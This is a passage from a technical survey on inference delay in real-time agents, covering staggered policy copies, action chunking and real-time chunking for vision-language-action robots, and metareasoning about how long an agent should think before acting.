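Once learning no longer blocks action, inference time limits how often the agent can act. At 60 frames per second, one copy of the earlier policy, which takes 100 milliseconds per inference, can choose an action for only one frame in six. Riemer and colleagues run more copies to choose actions for the other five.

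Suppose six copies start one frame apart, at frames 0 to 5. At frame 6, the first copy outputs an action based on frame 0 and starts again with the new observation. At frame 7, the second copy outputs an action based on frame 1 and does the same. From frame 6 on, the agent acts on every frame, and each action is based on an observation 6 frames old.

The agent reacts sooner on average, although inference is no faster. With one copy, if an event happens just after the copy has started, up to 6 frames pass before the next observation and another 6 before the action. With six staggered copies, one of them makes a new observation on every frame, so the reaction takes at most about 7 frames instead of 12.

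The copies have to stay evenly spaced in time. If all six started together, they would deliver six actions at the same moment, all based on the same observation. Five would be overwritten, and the default action would still run on five frames out of six. Copies that start evenly spaced can still drift together because computation times vary. Riemer and colleagues give two algorithms to prevent this drift.

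The first makes every copy take as long as the slowest computation so far. Each copy repeats these steps:

1. Wait for any delay that other copies have added to its schedule.
2. Observe the environment, choose an action, and time the computation.
3. If the computation was shorter than the longest so far, wait for the difference.
4. If it was longer, store the new maximum and add delays to the other copies' schedules to restore even spacing.
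5. Send the action.

For example, with six copies and a maximum inference time of 90 milliseconds, the copies are 15 milliseconds apart. If one of them takes 96 milliseconds, the spacing must grow to 16. The next copy in the cycle waits 1 extra millisecond, the one after it waits 2, and the last one waits 5.

The second algorithm uses the average computation time instead of the maximum. Each copy sends its action as soon as it has computed it, then updates the average. If the average has risen, the copies furthest behind in the cycle wait longest. If it has fallen, the copies closest behind wait longest. The waits shrink to zero as the estimate of the average settles. This algorithm needs fewer copies, but the gaps between actions remain irregular, which makes the task harder to learn.

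To act on every frame, the first algorithm needs one copy for each frame in the longest inference time, and the second needs one for each frame in the average inference time, both rounded up. If inference takes 20 milliseconds half the time and 100 milliseconds the other half, the first algorithm needs six copies and the second needs four. Riemer and colleagues saw the same pattern when half of an agent's actions were random, since picking a random action takes almost no time. Otherwise their inference times hardly varied, so they used the first algorithm in their game experiments.

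The number of copies needed to act on every frame grows in proportion to inference time. On the processor cores that Riemer and colleagues timed, a network with 1 million parameters would need 5 copies, one with 10 million would need 8, one with 100 million would need 70, and one with 1 billion would need about 596. Each copy ran on its own core. Copies on a single graphics processor would have to share its memory and bandwidth, so the gain could be smaller.

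Staggering also rules out the usual remedy for delay, which is to augment the agent's state with its pending actions. A copy that starts now can't account for the actions of the other five, which are still computing them, so it can overshoot like the robot on the line. Computing several actions at once, as an action chunk, would avoid this problem, but all of those actions would be based on the same old observation.

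### Slow models in Pokémon, Tetris and Atari

For the Pokémon experiments, Riemer and colleagues divided the game into 295 battles and 93 encounters with wild Pokémon, and the agent had to complete each one before moving on. They also ran enough learning processes to learn from every fifth frame. These processes applied their updates in a fixed order so that none overwrote another's updates.

With the 100-million-parameter network, the staggered agent progressed faster than a sequential agent, although its actions were based on observations more than a second old. The two made about equal progress per action, so the advantage came from acting more often. The old observations did little harm because the test was a game where little changes until the player acts.

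In Tetris, the agents first learned from one game played by a person, then played 2,000 games themselves. Even with the ten-second delay of a billion-parameter network, staggered agents scored much higher than sequential agents, which couldn't beat random play.

To isolate the effect of timing, Riemer and colleagues always trained a 1-million-parameter network and gave it the delays they had measured for larger ones, so no billion-parameter network played Tetris. They did the same in three Atari games. The results show how much delay an agent can tolerate in these games, but not whether a larger network would play well enough to justify its delay. Scores in Tetris and Pokémon were far below human level, and Riemer and colleagues expect that more skilled play would suffer more from such long delays.

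In Atari games, staggering helped most where the future was easy to predict. Krull changes so predictably that an agent can learn which action will suit the screen several seconds later. In Boxing, the opponent moves erratically and may have stepped away by the time a punch based on an old frame takes effect, so extra copies only produce more punches aimed at old positions.

### Running the layers in parallel

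Staggering leaves the age of each observation unchanged, so reducing that age requires changing the network itself. In the assembly-line design, which runs all the layers at once, an observation must still pass through every layer. Anokin and colleagues shorten the route with skip connections, which carry a signal past some of the layers.

Consider a network of three layers that take 20 milliseconds each:

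| Design | Time between actions | Age of the newest observation used | Reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer at a time | 60 ms | 60 ms | 60–120 ms |
| All layers at once | 20 ms | 60 ms | 60–80 ms |
| All layers at once, with skips | 20 ms | 20 ms | 20–40 ms |

With skip connections, each action combines several observations of different ages. The newest is 20 milliseconds old and has passed through only one layer, while older ones have passed through two or three. The network can therefore respond crudely to a sudden change and refine its response over the next 40 milliseconds. In a maze, for example, the walls don't move, so the agent can plan its route from an old observation and use the newest one to find its current position.

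The agent also receives its recent actions as inputs. This is possible because the network, unlike a staggered copy, has already produced nearly all the relevant actions by the time its last layer runs.

Anokin and colleagues tested several versions on simulated robots, simplified Atari games and small mazes. The best version for each group of tasks averaged 79% of an undelayed agent's score on the robots, 52% in the games and 96% in the mazes. The robot figure covers layers that take between 1 and 4 environment steps, while in the games and mazes a layer always took 1 step.

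To check that the skip connections provided a fast route, the researchers cut different connections in a trained agent that controlled a four-legged robot. The robot did poorly without the two shortest routes from observation to action, but still earned some reward without the connection from the last layer. However, ordinary skip connections also raised this robot's score from about 3,600 to 5,700 in a network with no delay, so it is not the best evidence for the method. On the other three robots, they made little difference without delay.

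The agent with skip connections scored about 7,900 on HalfCheetah. Anokin and colleagues also trained the same network to imitate an undelayed policy that scored 11,000, but it reached only about 7,600, so a better learning algorithm probably wouldn't have helped. The fast route has too few layers to make full use of the newest observation. Halving the time between observations made each layer's delay shorter relative to the robot's movements and raised the score to 87% of the undelayed agent's.

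The gain in speed depends on the hardware. On an A100 graphics processor, computing all layers together made a 100-layer network 350% faster. On an ordinary 32-core processor with well-optimized software, the gain was 6% for 10 layers and at most 1% for more than 20, because the layers lost time waiting for each other. The agents whose rewards were measured had at most five layers, so these results don't show whether a 100-layer agent would keep its performance.

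### Matching the remedy to the delay

Measuring how long each step takes is the best way to decide which change to make. In Yuan's large-batch setting, choosing an action took 2 milliseconds out of 161, so extra copies of the policy would have saved almost no time, while moving learning to another process cut the cycle from 200 milliseconds to 40. For a network that needs ten seconds to choose an action, extra copies would help a lot and moving learning would help very little. The two changes also work well together, and Riemer and colleagues used both separate learning processes and staggered copies of the policy.

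| Change | Extra computing power | Reaction time | Throughput | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act before learning | none | shorter by one learning update | unchanged | slow reactions to events that happen during an update |
| Learn in a separate process | one or two processes, plus memory for samples | no longer includes learning | limited by inference | outdated weights, or early settling on a poor policy |
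| Stagger copies of the policy | one copy per frame of inference time | at least one full inference | up to one action per frame | overwritten actions, or stale states in an unpredictable environment |
| Run layers in parallel, with skips | hardware that can run all layers at once | as little as one layer's time | one action per layer time | quick but crude actions, with scores that stay low after more training |

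All of these failures lower reward, so telling them apart takes a log of when the agent made the observation behind each action, which version of the weights it used, and whether the action reached the environment. If many actions never arrive, the copies have drifted together, and spacing them better will help. If all the actions arrive but the observations are old, more copies won't help, and the agent needs a faster network or a shorter path through its current one. If the observations are fresh but the weights are hundreds of updates old, the delay is in passing weights from the learner to the acting process.

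## Robots that carry out one batch of actions while computing the next

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that takes in camera images, the robot's state (such as its joint angles) and a written instruction such as "fold the towel", and outputs movements. Most VLAs build on a model already trained to connect images with text. VLAs have hundreds of millions or billions of parameters, and one inference takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds, but the arm they control often needs a new command every 20 milliseconds.

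VLAs close this gap with action chunks. One inference produces a sequence of future actions, often 50, which the robot carries out one by one. At 50 control steps per second, a chunk of 50 lasts one second. Chunks spread the time taken by a slow inference over many actions and keep the robot from changing its plan at every step. But the later actions in a chunk depend on an old image.

Many VLAs learn by imitation instead of reinforcement learning. To train the VLA described in *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), Xiaomi recorded people steering robots through 338 hours of Lego disassembly and 400 hours of towel folding. Imitation involves no reward, but it has the same timing problem. The recordings pair each image with the actions the operator performed from that moment on, so the model learns to respond as if inference took no time.

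### Pausing, switching and blending

Xiaomi's model needs 80 milliseconds per inference on a consumer graphics card. That would be 4 steps at 50 steps per second, although Xiaomi's own robot runs at 30 steps per second. OpenVLA, an older model with 7 billion parameters, needs 321 milliseconds on a data-center processor even in a version optimized for speed, according to *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025). At 50 steps per second, that is 16 steps, rounded down as is usual in papers on VLAs. The network connection also affects the delay. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) lists estimates for π0, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, that range from 0 steps on a fast processor next to the robot to 13 steps on a slow cloud server reached over 4G.

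Suppose the robot carries out 25 actions from each chunk, which takes half a second. In the simplest scheme, a form of blocking control, it then holds still until the next chunk is ready. If inference takes 80 milliseconds, the robot is still 14% of the time, and if it takes 321 milliseconds, 39%. The pauses also make the robot move differently from the demonstrations it learned from.

Waiting also slows reactions. *VLASH* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the longest possible reaction time as D + 2L, where D is the time the robot takes to execute one chunk and L is the inference time. If something changes just after the robot takes an image, the robot must finish the current inference, a whole chunk and another inference before it responds. For the two models above, that takes 660 milliseconds and 1.14 seconds.

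Running inference while the robot moves removes the pauses. If each inference starts as soon as the last one ends, the longest reaction time falls to 2L, or 160 and 642 milliseconds. In the simplest version, the robot switches to a new chunk as soon as it arrives and skips the 4 or 16 actions whose time has already passed. But the old and new chunks may follow different plans. Black and colleagues describe an arm approaching an obstacle, with the old chunk leading over it and the new one under it. Either plan works, but switching halfway makes the arm jerk, with an acceleration unlike anything in its training data.

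Blending the two chunks, for example by averaging the actions they give for the same moment, softens the jerk. But if one chunk goes over the obstacle and the other goes under it, their average can run straight into the obstacle. Black and colleagues tried two versions of blending on a real two-armed robot. With 100 milliseconds of added delay, both made the arms oscillate so strongly that they triggered the robot's protective stop.

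### Real-time chunking

Black and colleagues' real-time chunking (RTC) ties each new chunk to the old one while the model is generating the new one. For example, a chunk might have 16 actions and inference might last 4 steps. Once the robot has carried out 5 actions, 11 are left.

1. The program takes the newest observation and starts an inference in the background. The robot continues with the old chunk.
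2. The program assumes that this inference will take as long as the slowest recent one, here 4 steps. The next 4 old actions will run whatever the model computes, so they become the fixed beginning of the new chunk.
3. The 7 old actions after those may still change. They serve as a guide, with a weight that falls from 0.71 for the first to 0.01 for the last.
4. The final 5 actions have no counterpart in the old chunk, and the model generates them freely.
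5. When the inference ends, the robot switches to the new chunk at its fifth action.

The fixed actions are pending actions, so RTC in effect gives the model an augmented state.

Filling in the rest relies on how these models generate actions. They start from random noise and remove it in a few passes, 5 in this case. Image generators that work this way can fill a hole in a picture so that it fits its surroundings, which is called inpainting. RTC does the same with a chunk. In each pass, the model proposes a change v to the noisy chunk A, and RTC replaces it with

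v′ = v + g (A_old − Â)ᵀ W (∂Â/∂A)

Here Â is the model's current estimate of the finished chunk, A_old contains the old actions, and W contains the weights from steps 2 and 3 (1 for fixed actions, 0 for free ones). The last factor describes how the finished chunk responds to changes in the noisy one, and g sets the strength of the correction, up to a limit. The correction pushes the new chunk toward the old one where the weights are high. Computing the last factor takes extra time because the program has to run backward through the network in every pass.

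Between the start of one inference and the start of the next, the robot must carry out at least as many actions as it does during a single inference. The current chunk must then have enough actions left to cover the next inference. RTC therefore works only if inference takes no longer than half a chunk. With chunks of 50 actions at 50 steps per second, the limit is half a second.

Black and colleagues tested RTC with π0.5, a successor of π0, on six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and folding laundry. The delay was about 6 steps, and they raised it to about 11 and 16 by adding 100 and 200 milliseconds. RTC worked equally fast at all three delays, while stop-and-wait became steadily slower. Even with the pauses excluded, RTC finished tasks sooner because the robot made fewer mistakes that it had to correct. RTC's advantage in the final score was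 large for the candle, the only task that allowed no second attempt. But in most of these tasks little moves except what the robot itself moves, so an old image is still mostly right, and the results are weaker evidence of how RTC would perform at a task like catching a ball.

The backward passes increased inference time from 76 to 97 milliseconds in these tests, but the increase depends on the setup. In *Same Path, Less Time* (2026), they multiplied inference time for π0.5 by 1.79, which doubled the delay the method is meant to compensate for, from three 50-millisecond steps to six. FreeBar, the method introduced in *Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), avoids the backward passes by calculating the correction directly from the difference between old and new actions. It cut inference time by more than 45% compared with RTC.

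In Kinetix, a simulator with tasks such as throwing, catching and balancing, FreeBar succeeded in 68.3% of attempts with a delay of 4 steps, compared with 61.4% for RTC and 49.0% for plain switching. On simulated household tasks with a large VLA and a delay of 3 steps, the three methods' success rates were much closer, at 71.4%, 70.0% and 68.6%.

### Practicing with fixed actions during training

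Another way to avoid the extra computation is to train the model to continue from fixed actions. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) does this with three changes to ordinary training. For each demonstration, the program picks a random delay d and gives the model the first d actions without noise. It adds noise only to the remaining actions, which requires a separate noise level for each action. It also corrects the model only for errors in those remaining actions. When the robot runs, the model receives the pending actions without noise and generates the rest, with no backward passes.

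On Kinetix, this training-time version did better than the original at delays of 2 steps or more, and very slightly worse at delays of 0 or 1. On a real robot that built cardboard boxes and made espresso, the two versions had similar success rates and speeds, and both were clearly faster than stop-and-wait. The training-time version had a total latency of 108 milliseconds, compared with 135 for the original.

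Unlike step 3 of RTC, it can't use the old actions beyond the fixed ones as a guide, though *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026) has since added such a guide. The designer also has to choose the range of delays for training.

The fixed actions can also mislead the model. Successive actions tend to be similar, so during training a model can do well by continuing the fixed actions and making little use of the image. Xiaomi's team saw the result in a robot that folded towels. When the robot picked up several layers at once, flinging the towel couldn't flatten it, but the robot kept flinging it instead of taking a new grip. The team then changed the network so that only the first few new actions could draw on the fixed ones, and output rose from about 1 towel per minute to 1.2.

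### Rolling the robot's state forward

VLASH, by Tang and colleagues, corrects the model's input instead. It uses the pending actions to calculate where the robot will be when the new chunk starts. If the gripper is at 30 centimeters and four pending actions will each move it by half a centimeter, VLASH gives the model a gripper position of 32 centimeters. The model plans the new chunk from this future position and the current image.

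Ordinary VLAs make too little use of the robot's state for this to work, because the image usually contains the same information. Tang and colleagues therefore fine-tune the model on examples that pair the image from time t with the robot's state and target actions from a few steps later. The same image then requires different actions depending on the state, so the model has to use the state.

Rolling forward predicts only the robot's own state, not where a ball, a person's hand or a sliding cup will be when the new chunk starts. Even the robot's predicted position can be wrong if the gripper bumps into something on the way. The fine-tuning may help with predictable changes, since it uses the actions of a person who responded to the later scene, but it can't help with unpredictable ones.

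Tang and colleagues had a robot return ping-pong balls and play whack-a-mole, in which a player hits targets that light up at random. π0.5 controlled the arm in every case:

| Method | Balls returned | Average whack-a-mole score |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and wait | 0 of 20 | 3.2 |
| Switch on arrival | 0 of 20 | 8.6 |
| RTC | 0 of 20 | 11.0 |
| VLASH | 11 of 20 | 28.8 |

On a similar graphics card, the longest possible reaction times were 559 milliseconds for stop-and-wait, 99 for RTC and 59 for VLASH. Most of the stop-and-wait time is the half second spent carrying out 25 actions. Stopping after every 5 actions would reduce it to about 159 milliseconds, but the robot would pause about eight times a second. The 40-millisecond difference between RTC and VLASH seems small for a jump from 0 returns to 11, so the special fine-tuning may also have contributed.

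Later methods try to predict the scene too. *JEPA-Tuner* (Qu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains a predictor that uses the current image, the robot's state and the pending actions to estimate the model's internal description of the scene at the start of the next chunk. This resembles the forward model in Delayed-Q. The predictor can predict that a cup will move with the gripper holding it, but not that someone will knock the cup over.

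### Comparisons on the same tasks

In May 2026, Agouzoul compared four methods in simulation: RTC, the training-time version of RTC, VLASH and A2C2. A2C2 leaves the large model unchanged and adds a small network that runs at every control step and uses the newest observation to correct the next action in the chunk.

On ten Kinetix tasks with chunks of 16 actions, A2C2 succeeded in more than 90% of attempts at a delay of 8 steps, while plain switching fell below 40%. With chunks of 30 actions and long delays, RTC was barely better than switching. The training-time version did about equally well whichever range of delays it had trained on. VLASH was more sensitive to that range. Training it for delays of up to 15 steps instead of 4 helped at long delays but lowered its success rate by almost 10 percentage points at short ones.

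The second test used LIBERO, a set of 40 tasks for a simulated arm, with SmolVLA, a small VLA that outputs 50 actions at a time. These are approximate success rates:

| Method | No delay | Delay of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Switch on arrival | 61% | 10–12% |
| RTC | 75% | 20% |
| Training-time RTC | 57–60% | 25–33% |
| VLASH, trained for delays up to 8 or 16 | 57–61% | 55–56% |
| A2C2 | 70% | 58% |

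The VLASH figures are too favorable because the model received the robot's true future state from the recorded demonstrations instead of an estimate. RTC may have been at a disadvantage at long delays. A likely cause is that the robot carried out all 50 actions of a chunk in the test, which leaves no old actions to hold fixed. This is likelier than Agouzoul's suggestion that SmolVLA's longer chunks increase the share of fixed actions, since at a given delay a longer chunk makes that share smaller. RTC's lead without delay is also odd, since there is nothing to compensate for. It may have used newer images, because its listed settings allow a new inference after 10 actions.

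A2C2 has done less well on real robots. In *Acting While Understanding* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), it succeeded in only 40% of attempts on six tasks, compared with 65% for SmolVLA with stop-and-wait. Both served as reference points, so the comparison was less controlled than the simulated one, but it is a reason to test A2C2 on the actual robot before relying on it.

*World Action Models in Real Time* (2026), a deployment study from August, used a two-armed robot with a much longer delay. Its model predicts video as well as actions, and the whole path from camera to command took about 8 steps at 10 steps per second, or 800 milliseconds. Each method had five attempts at each task. The figures are average scores out of 100, with points for partial progress, so they aren't success rates:

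| Method | Pick objects off a conveyor | Put a block into a slot | Put food into a microwave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and wait | 20 | 72.5 | 96 |
| Switch on arrival | 20 | 40 | 44 |
| Blend finished chunks | 40 | 37.5 | 80 |
| Blend while generating | 80 | 27.5 | 80 |
| Training-time RTC | 96 | 70 | 96 |

Stop-and-wait failed only where the objects kept moving. With the block and the microwave, it scored as well as training-time RTC but took longer, at 19 seconds instead of 12 for the block and 85 instead of 69 for the microwave. Blending during generation produced the smoothest movements but was the least precise with the block.

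The original RTC scored only 30 on the conveyor task, although it had matched its training-time version on the box and espresso tasks. The delay covered at least 8 of the 24 actions in each conveyor chunk, compared with about 7 of 50 in the other two tasks, and the new chunks often departed from the actions that should have been fixed. Agouzoul likewise found that RTC performed worse as the delay took up more of the chunk.

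None of these methods could handle an obstacle that suddenly appeared. Avoiding it requires a new chunk that departs from the old one, but these methods tie the two together, so the arm keeps moving into the obstacle.

### Splitting the model

One response is to run part of the model faster. Yan and colleagues split a VLA into a slow part that interprets the image and the instruction, and a fast part that chooses actions. The fast part runs at every control step, using the robot's current state, its recent actions and the latest finished interpretation. During training, they deliberately gave it outdated interpretations. On their six real tasks, the split version of a VLA called UniVLA succeeded in 93.3% of attempts, compared with 78.3% for the ordinary version with stop-and-wait. The fast part could produce 35.6 outputs per second, about ten times as many as the whole model. But the robot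 still can't respond to a new obstacle until the slow part has processed an image of it.

*Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026) tested how much of the benefit comes from training. In simulation, running the two parts separately did slightly worse than waiting for both. Training the fast part on outdated inputs then raised success by 3.2 to 7.2 percentage points. The robot had to wait only for image preparation and the fast part, which together took about 50 milliseconds. The slow part took 53 to 193 milliseconds, depending on its size. A designer can therefore use a larger model for understanding without slowing every action.

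### Choosing a method, and recognizing the wrong one

If the scene stays still and speed matters little, few methods do better than stopping and waiting. In Xiaomi's Lego tests, the two stop-and-wait methods were slightly more accurate than the two that kept moving. RTC or FreeBar is a sensible choice when the delay is a few steps and the model can't be retrained. If retraining is possible, training-time RTC adds no overhead when the robot runs, and it has the best results on a real robot with a long delay. VLASH suits a robot that can calculate its own future position accurately and whose delay is known in advance. When objects move unpredictably during a long delay, the robot needs a fast path from new observations to actions, such as A2C2 or a split model.

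Regular pauses in the robot's movements suggest that the choice was wrong, because they mean that chunks run out before new ones arrive. Starting inference earlier usually removes the pauses, but *When to Switch* (2026) points out that some idle time remains if inference takes longer than carrying out a chunk. Removing it then requires a faster model or longer chunks, and the last actions of a long chunk are less reliable.

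A robot may jerk when it switches chunks for two reasons, which can be told apart with a log of inference times. If the jerks follow inferences that took longer than expected, the robot is starting the new chunk at the wrong action. The deployment study found that no blending could fix this, while overestimating the delay did little harm. If the jerks also occur when inference is on time, the old and new chunks call for different motions, and RTC or its training-time version should help.

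Late reactions are easier to overlook because the movement can be smooth. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes jumps between chunks from actions within a chunk that no longer fit what the robot observes. Smoothing removes only the jumps. A simple test is to move the target while the robot is reaching for it. If the arm goes smoothly to the old position and corrects itself after about 2L, the model is responding as fast as it can, and only a faster path will help. If the correction takes much longer, either inference isn't starting often enough or the model is copying its fixed actions, as Xiaomi's robot did with the towel.

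## Deciding how long to think

A robot that runs the same network before every action takes about the same time to choose each one. Its designer can shorten that delay or compensate for it, but the robot can't control it. A program that searches through possible futures can stop after a millisecond with a rough answer or search for half a second and find a better one. If the world waits, more searching can only help. But if the program is driving in traffic, the other cars keep moving while it searches, just as they do while it steers or brakes. Thinking is therefore an action with consequences, and an agent can estimate their value and learn from experience when thinking longer is worth the delay.

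Suppose an agent can think for one to four environment steps, and each step after the first has a fixed cost because the situation gets worse in the meantime:

| Steps of thinking | Value of the action found | Net value if a step costs 0.8 | Net value if a step costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 12 | 11.2 | 9 |
| 3 | 13 | 11.4 | 7 |
| 4 | 13.3 | 10.9 | 4.3 |

If each step of thinking takes 0.8 off the agent's reward, the agent should think for three steps, since the third step adds 1 and the fourth only 0.3. If each step takes off 3, it should act after the first, because the second adds only 2. If both situations are equally common, an agent that picks the right thinking time in each averages 10.7. The best fixed thinking time is two steps, which averages 10.1 but isn't the best choice in either situation.

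### The value of a computation

The idea that a rational agent should take into account the resources its own reasoning uses goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good. His *Rational Decisions*, which grew out of a 1951 lecture, is about how probability relates to rational behavior. According to *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989), Good distinguished two types of rationality. Type I follows the axioms of decision theory regardless of the resources reasoning uses, while Type II takes those resources into account.

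Horvitz and colleagues turned this into a quantity that a program can estimate. In its simplest form, it is

value of computation = E[ quality of the decision afterwards ] − quality of the decision now − cost of the time

where E is the average over the results the computation might have. Muppidi and colleagues credit Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald with making the idea practical in 1991, using the same definition.

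Horvitz and colleagues' main example is a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. If she is in respiratory failure, she needs a ventilator at once. If she isn't, the ventilator could mean a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. A program can calculate the probability of respiratory failure from her symptoms, but the calculation is slow.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an unnecessary ventilator counts as a loss of 3 points and a missed respiratory failure as a loss of 7. Treatment is then the better choice whenever the probability of failure is above 0.3. The program's rough estimate is 0.5, so if it must decide now, it recommends treatment, with an expected loss of 1.5. If the full calculation will give either 0.4 or 0.6, it has no value, because the program will recommend treatment either way. If it will give either 0.1 or 0.9 with equal probability,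 the program will recommend against treatment at 0.1 and for it at 0.9. The expected loss falls to 0.5, so the calculation is worth 1 point before accounting for the delay.

The delay does harm only if the result is 0.9 and the patient really is in respiratory failure, which happens 45% of the time. If treating her late loses one extra point, the average loss from the delay is 0.45 and the program should finish the calculation. If it loses 3 extra points, the average loss is 1.35 and the program should recommend the ventilator immediately.

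*Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), a student's summary of a chapter from Russell and Wefald's book, lists the same two reasons not to compute: the loss from the delay can outweigh the gain, or the result can make no difference. The second reason can apply even when an agent is very uncertain about its situation.

### Algorithms that can stop at any time

Choosing how long to think makes sense only if the program has an answer to give when it stops. *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) introduced the term "anytime algorithm" for a procedure that can stop at any moment and return an answer, with better answers the longer it runs. Such a procedure must also be able to pause and resume with little overhead.

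Their example is a robot beside a conveyor belt. A partition hides part of the belt, and someone behind it puts objects down at irregular intervals. The robot has to classify each object after it comes into view and before it reaches the end of the belt. Longer analysis makes the right classification more likely, but several objects may need attention at once. A procedure that always takes two seconds produces no classification for an object that leaves after one and a half.

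Dean and Boddy describe each procedure by a performance profile, a curve of the answer's value against the time spent on it. If every profile has diminishing returns, a simple algorithm can divide the robot's time. It starts with the last stretch of time, when only one object is left on the belt, and works backward. It gives each slice of time to the available object whose answer would increase most in value.

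For instance, object A might leave the belt in two seconds and object B in three. One second of analysis raises the chance of classifying A correctly by 40 percentage points, and a further second raises it by 30. For B, the successive gains are 50, 45 and 5. A scheduler that works forward from the present and always takes the largest gain spends all three seconds on B, for a total of 100 points. The backward algorithm first gives the third second to B, because A has left by then. It then splits the two earlier seconds between A and B, for a total of 135.

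With a formula for the profile, the best thinking time can take a single line to calculate. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, consider an answer whose value after t seconds is 1 − e^(−kt), where k is the speed of improvement. If each second costs c, the best time to stop is

t* = ln(k/c) / k

At that moment, the value gained by thinking for another instant equals the value lost to the delay. With k at 0.1 and c at 0.04, the program should think for 9.16 seconds. Doubling c to 0.08 cuts the thinking time to 2.23 seconds and the net value from 0.23 to 0.02. If c is at least as large as k, the program should act at once.

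These formulas assume that a longer computation always gives a better answer. Dean and Boddy point out that this can fail when the computation starts from sensor readings that go out of date. A robot that takes its readings early has more time to think but has to extrapolate further, and an agent with a stale state faces the same trade-off. Dean and Boddy suggest making the value depend on both the thinking time and the age of the readings.

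### Moving before the plan is complete

*Real-Time Heuristic Search* (Korf, 1987) pointed out a more basic problem with classical search algorithms, which could not commit to a first move until they had found a complete solution. Korf's alternative, Real-Time A* (RTA*), looks a fixed number of moves ahead, estimates how far each resulting position is from the goal, and makes one move toward the most promising one. It then searches again from the new position.

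An agent that plans so little could walk in circles. To prevent this, RTA* stores, for each position it leaves, the estimated cost of the best alternative it passed up there. It turns back when going on looks worse than returning to that alternative. In a 1988 paper with the same main title, Korf proved that RTA* always reaches the goal if the number of positions is finite, every move has a positive cost, and the goal is reachable from every position. The last condition excludes dead ends, where one hasty move can make the goal unreachable.

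Korf tested RTA* on sliding-tile puzzles. In the 15-tile version, looking 22 moves ahead gave solutions of 106 moves on average, twice the shortest possible. In the 24-tile version, looking 25 moves ahead gave solutions of about 400 moves, compared with an estimated 100 for the shortest. These were the first solutions to that puzzle found by heuristic search. RTA* thus keeps the time per move constant, but its solutions are much longer than necessary.

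An agent can also act to give itself more time to think. *Planning Time to Think* (Cserna, Ruml and Frank, 2017) gives the example of a driver who slows down to read a map before a motorway exit. Ordinary planners never do this, because if two actions lead to the same place, they discard the slower one.

Suppose a robot can reach a junction in 1 second or in 2. From there, one route takes 10 seconds. The other is equally likely to take 6 or 16, and the robot needs the extra second of planning to find out which. If it hurries, it has to choose by the averages, so it takes the 10-second route and arrives after 11 seconds. If it goes slowly, it can pick the faster route, which takes 8 seconds on average, so the whole trip averages 10 seconds.

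Cserna and colleagues' planner, Slo'RTS, makes this comparison by predicting how much its estimate of each route could change during an action. It chose the slow action when one estimate was reliable and the other route might turn out much better. It chose the fast action when both estimates were reliable, or when both were uncertain but the routes looked about equally good. In mazes with irreversible turnoffs, it reached the goal sooner than a standard real-time planner. The researchers designed the mazes to contain such decisions, so the results show that slowing down can help, but not how often.

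An earlier planner could also get more time to think, but only by standing still. This requires an action that uses time and changes nothing, which a car in moving traffic does not have.

### Deciding how long to decide

One objection is that choosing a thinking time also takes time, so the agent should first decide how long to spend on that choice, then how long to spend on that decision, and so on without end.

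The statistician L. J. Savage raised a similar worry in 1967, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. Under the standard theory, someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π should calculate it, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, and suspected but could not prove that this would lead to a paradox. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) prove that choosing which deliberation to do is itself computationally hard in three settings that most real systems would face.

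One way to limit the time spent deciding how long to think is to use a rule that takes much less time than the thinking it controls. Dean and Boddy leave the scheduler's running time out of their analysis because the scheduler is simple and the number of objects is small. Horvitz and Breese include it, and in their example evaluating the formula takes 0.01 seconds, about a thousandth of the 9.16 seconds of thinking it prescribes.

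They don't think this share should always be tiny. Sometimes a program can spend time looking for a better method that solves the problem faster. It should keep looking as long as each second of looking saves more than a second of solving.

The other reply is to settle the rule beforehand, when there is plenty of time. Weatherson's *Ties* (2024) describes a shopper who takes the nearest can of chickpeas, checks the date on the milk, and opens the egg carton to look for cracks. He doesn't turn the carton over, because the eggs fell on the floor the one time he tried. He doesn't calculate in the shop whether each check is worthwhile. Weatherson argues that it is rational to accept a slightly worse expected outcome in exchange for an easier way of choosing.

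Both replies end the regress by accepting a good rule at the top level, without showing that it is the best possible one. That seems enough for building agents. The hardness results don't prevent this, because they concern finding the best choice of deliberation, and a rule can be useful without finding it. Savage's question of whether a theory of perfect rationality can include the time and effort of applying it remains open.

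### A reflex, a search and a gate

In Muppidi and colleagues (2026), the agent learns in advance a rule for choosing its thinking time, and the rule takes little compute to apply. They call the setting variable-delay real-time reinforcement learning because the agent chooses its own delay, whereas in fixed-delay models the delay is given.

The agent has three parts:

- The planner is a Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out possible continuations one by one and concentrates on the promising ones. A neural network suggests moves and judges positions, as in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go.
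- The reflex policy is the same neural network without the search, which makes it fast enough to act on every frame.
- The gate is a small network that decides how many frames, k, the next search may use.

In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, k can be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the planner runs 32 simulations per frame. If the gate picks 4, the reflex policy controls the game for three frames, using the current observation at each frame. Meanwhile, the search starts from the state in which the gate made its choice. It first simulates the same three reflex actions, so that it plans for the state in which its action will take effect. On the fourth frame, the agent carries out the planned action and the gate chooses again.

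The planner gets an average of 32 simulations per frame whatever the value of k. Over four frames, an agent with k = 1 carries out four actions planned with 32 simulations each, while an agent with k = 4 carries out three reflex actions and one action planned with 128 simulations.

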